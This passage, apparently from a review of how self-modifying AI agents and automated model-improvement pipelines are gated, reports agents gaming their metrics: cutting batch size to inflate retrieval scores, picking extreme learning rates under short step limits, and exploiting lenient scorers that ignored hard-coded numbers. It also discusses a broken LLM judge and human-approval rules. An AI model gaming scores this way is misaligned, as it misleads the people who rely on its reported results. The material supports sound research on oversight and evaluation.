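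In a separate session, the agents raised the scores without improving the model by reducing the batch size (the number of examples the model processes together) from about 8,000 to 1,000. The model has to pick the right item for each user from among the other items in the batch, so a smaller batch makes the task easier. If the model ranks the right item above 99.9% of the alternatives, about eight wrong items will rank above it in a batch of 8,000, but only about one in a batch of 1,000. People noticed the exploit and reversed the change.

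The margin ε does not help here, because the score gain is large and repeatable. The rule must also require that the incumbent and the candidate face the same test. Even the same test can favour the wrong changes if it is too short. When Pan and colleagues limited the number of training steps, the agents consistently chose very high learning rates, which improved the results within the limit.

### A gate that refused a higher score

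Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports a gate that turned down a change with a higher score. The system is a research agent that can edit its own prompts, tools, skills and notes, but not the program that tests those edits. That program accepts an edit under three main conditions:

- The score must not fall by more than 0.03, either on the tasks used for development or on a held-out set.
- The cost must be at most 1.5 times the incumbent's.
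- If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it.

The candidate consisted of four notes that the system had drawn from 16 earlier runs. One advised that before starting a new search, the agent should list the approaches it had already tried.

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score on development tasks | 0.927 | 0.944 |
| Score on held-out tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 |
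| Cost | $2.72 | $5.50 |

The gate rejected the candidate because it cost 2.02 times as much. A greedy rule based on the development score would have accepted it. But each task ran only once, and the gain of 0.017 is below the gate's noise threshold of 0.03, so it is unclear whether the notes helped.

The gate may also have tested the wrong thing, because the notes came mostly from long mathematical searches and the gate used five small programming tasks, such as parsing a file and colouring a graph. The held-out score was already at its maximum, so it could show a decline but not an improvement. This was the system's only gated attempt to change itself, so it is an example of a cost limit being applied, not evidence that the gate can detect harmful changes.

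The rule about large gains treats an unusually good result as a possible measurement error. Ganesan had reason to suspect such errors, because agents exploited lenient scoring in their research tasks four times. In one case, a model seemed to shrink from five adjustable numbers to one, but only because the scorer did not count numbers written directly into the code. But the limit of 0.3 is useful only when scores are low. The incumbent scored 0.927 out of 1, so no edit could have raised its average by more than 0.073.

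Small scoring errors can also get past every automatic check. In another run, the agents looked for a shorter sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list in order. The scoring was reversed, so adding a useless comparison to the best known network would have raised its score from 0.45 to 0.55. The checks had confirmed that the scorer accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not that it gave shorter ones higher scores. The agents did not exploit the error, and the run ended with a network that matched the known record.

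### When a change can go live without a person

The developers of a commercial platform that improves customers' agents found a fault in one of their own gates (Wang and Qi, 2026, *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*). The gate used an LLM judge to rate the variety of each training set before the platform used the set to update a model. The judge was instructed to lower the rating if a few sources supplied most of the examples, but the deployed version did not follow this instruction. It returned 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the data were.

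Imbalance had no effect on the judge's score in 9 of the 37 configurations tested, and the gate never reported an error. All nine used the smallest of the three judge models. The developers chose the configurations, so 9 in 37 is not an estimate of how often such gates fail. They recommend a simple test for this fault, which is to remove the property the judge should measure and see whether its score changes. Replacing the general instruction with an explicit limit also worked. When told to give at most 0.10 if one source supplied more than half of the data, the judge did so in all 16 settings where the limit applied.

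Their platform now lets a change go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and someone has measured how well the judge agrees with a trusted check. The measure is a correlation, which is 0 for a judge that always gives the same answer. Edits to prompts, tools and skills can qualify, but changes to a model's weights always need human approval.

Wang and Qi tested the first condition with an airline customer-service agent. Restoring a saved prompt brought back the old behaviour to within normal variation, but three attempts to reconstruct the old prompt failed to do so. The accepted changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were in force, improving some and worsening others. Restoring the prompt could not undo those results. The second condition is harder to apply, because the experiments did not establish how strong a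 judge's agreement must be.
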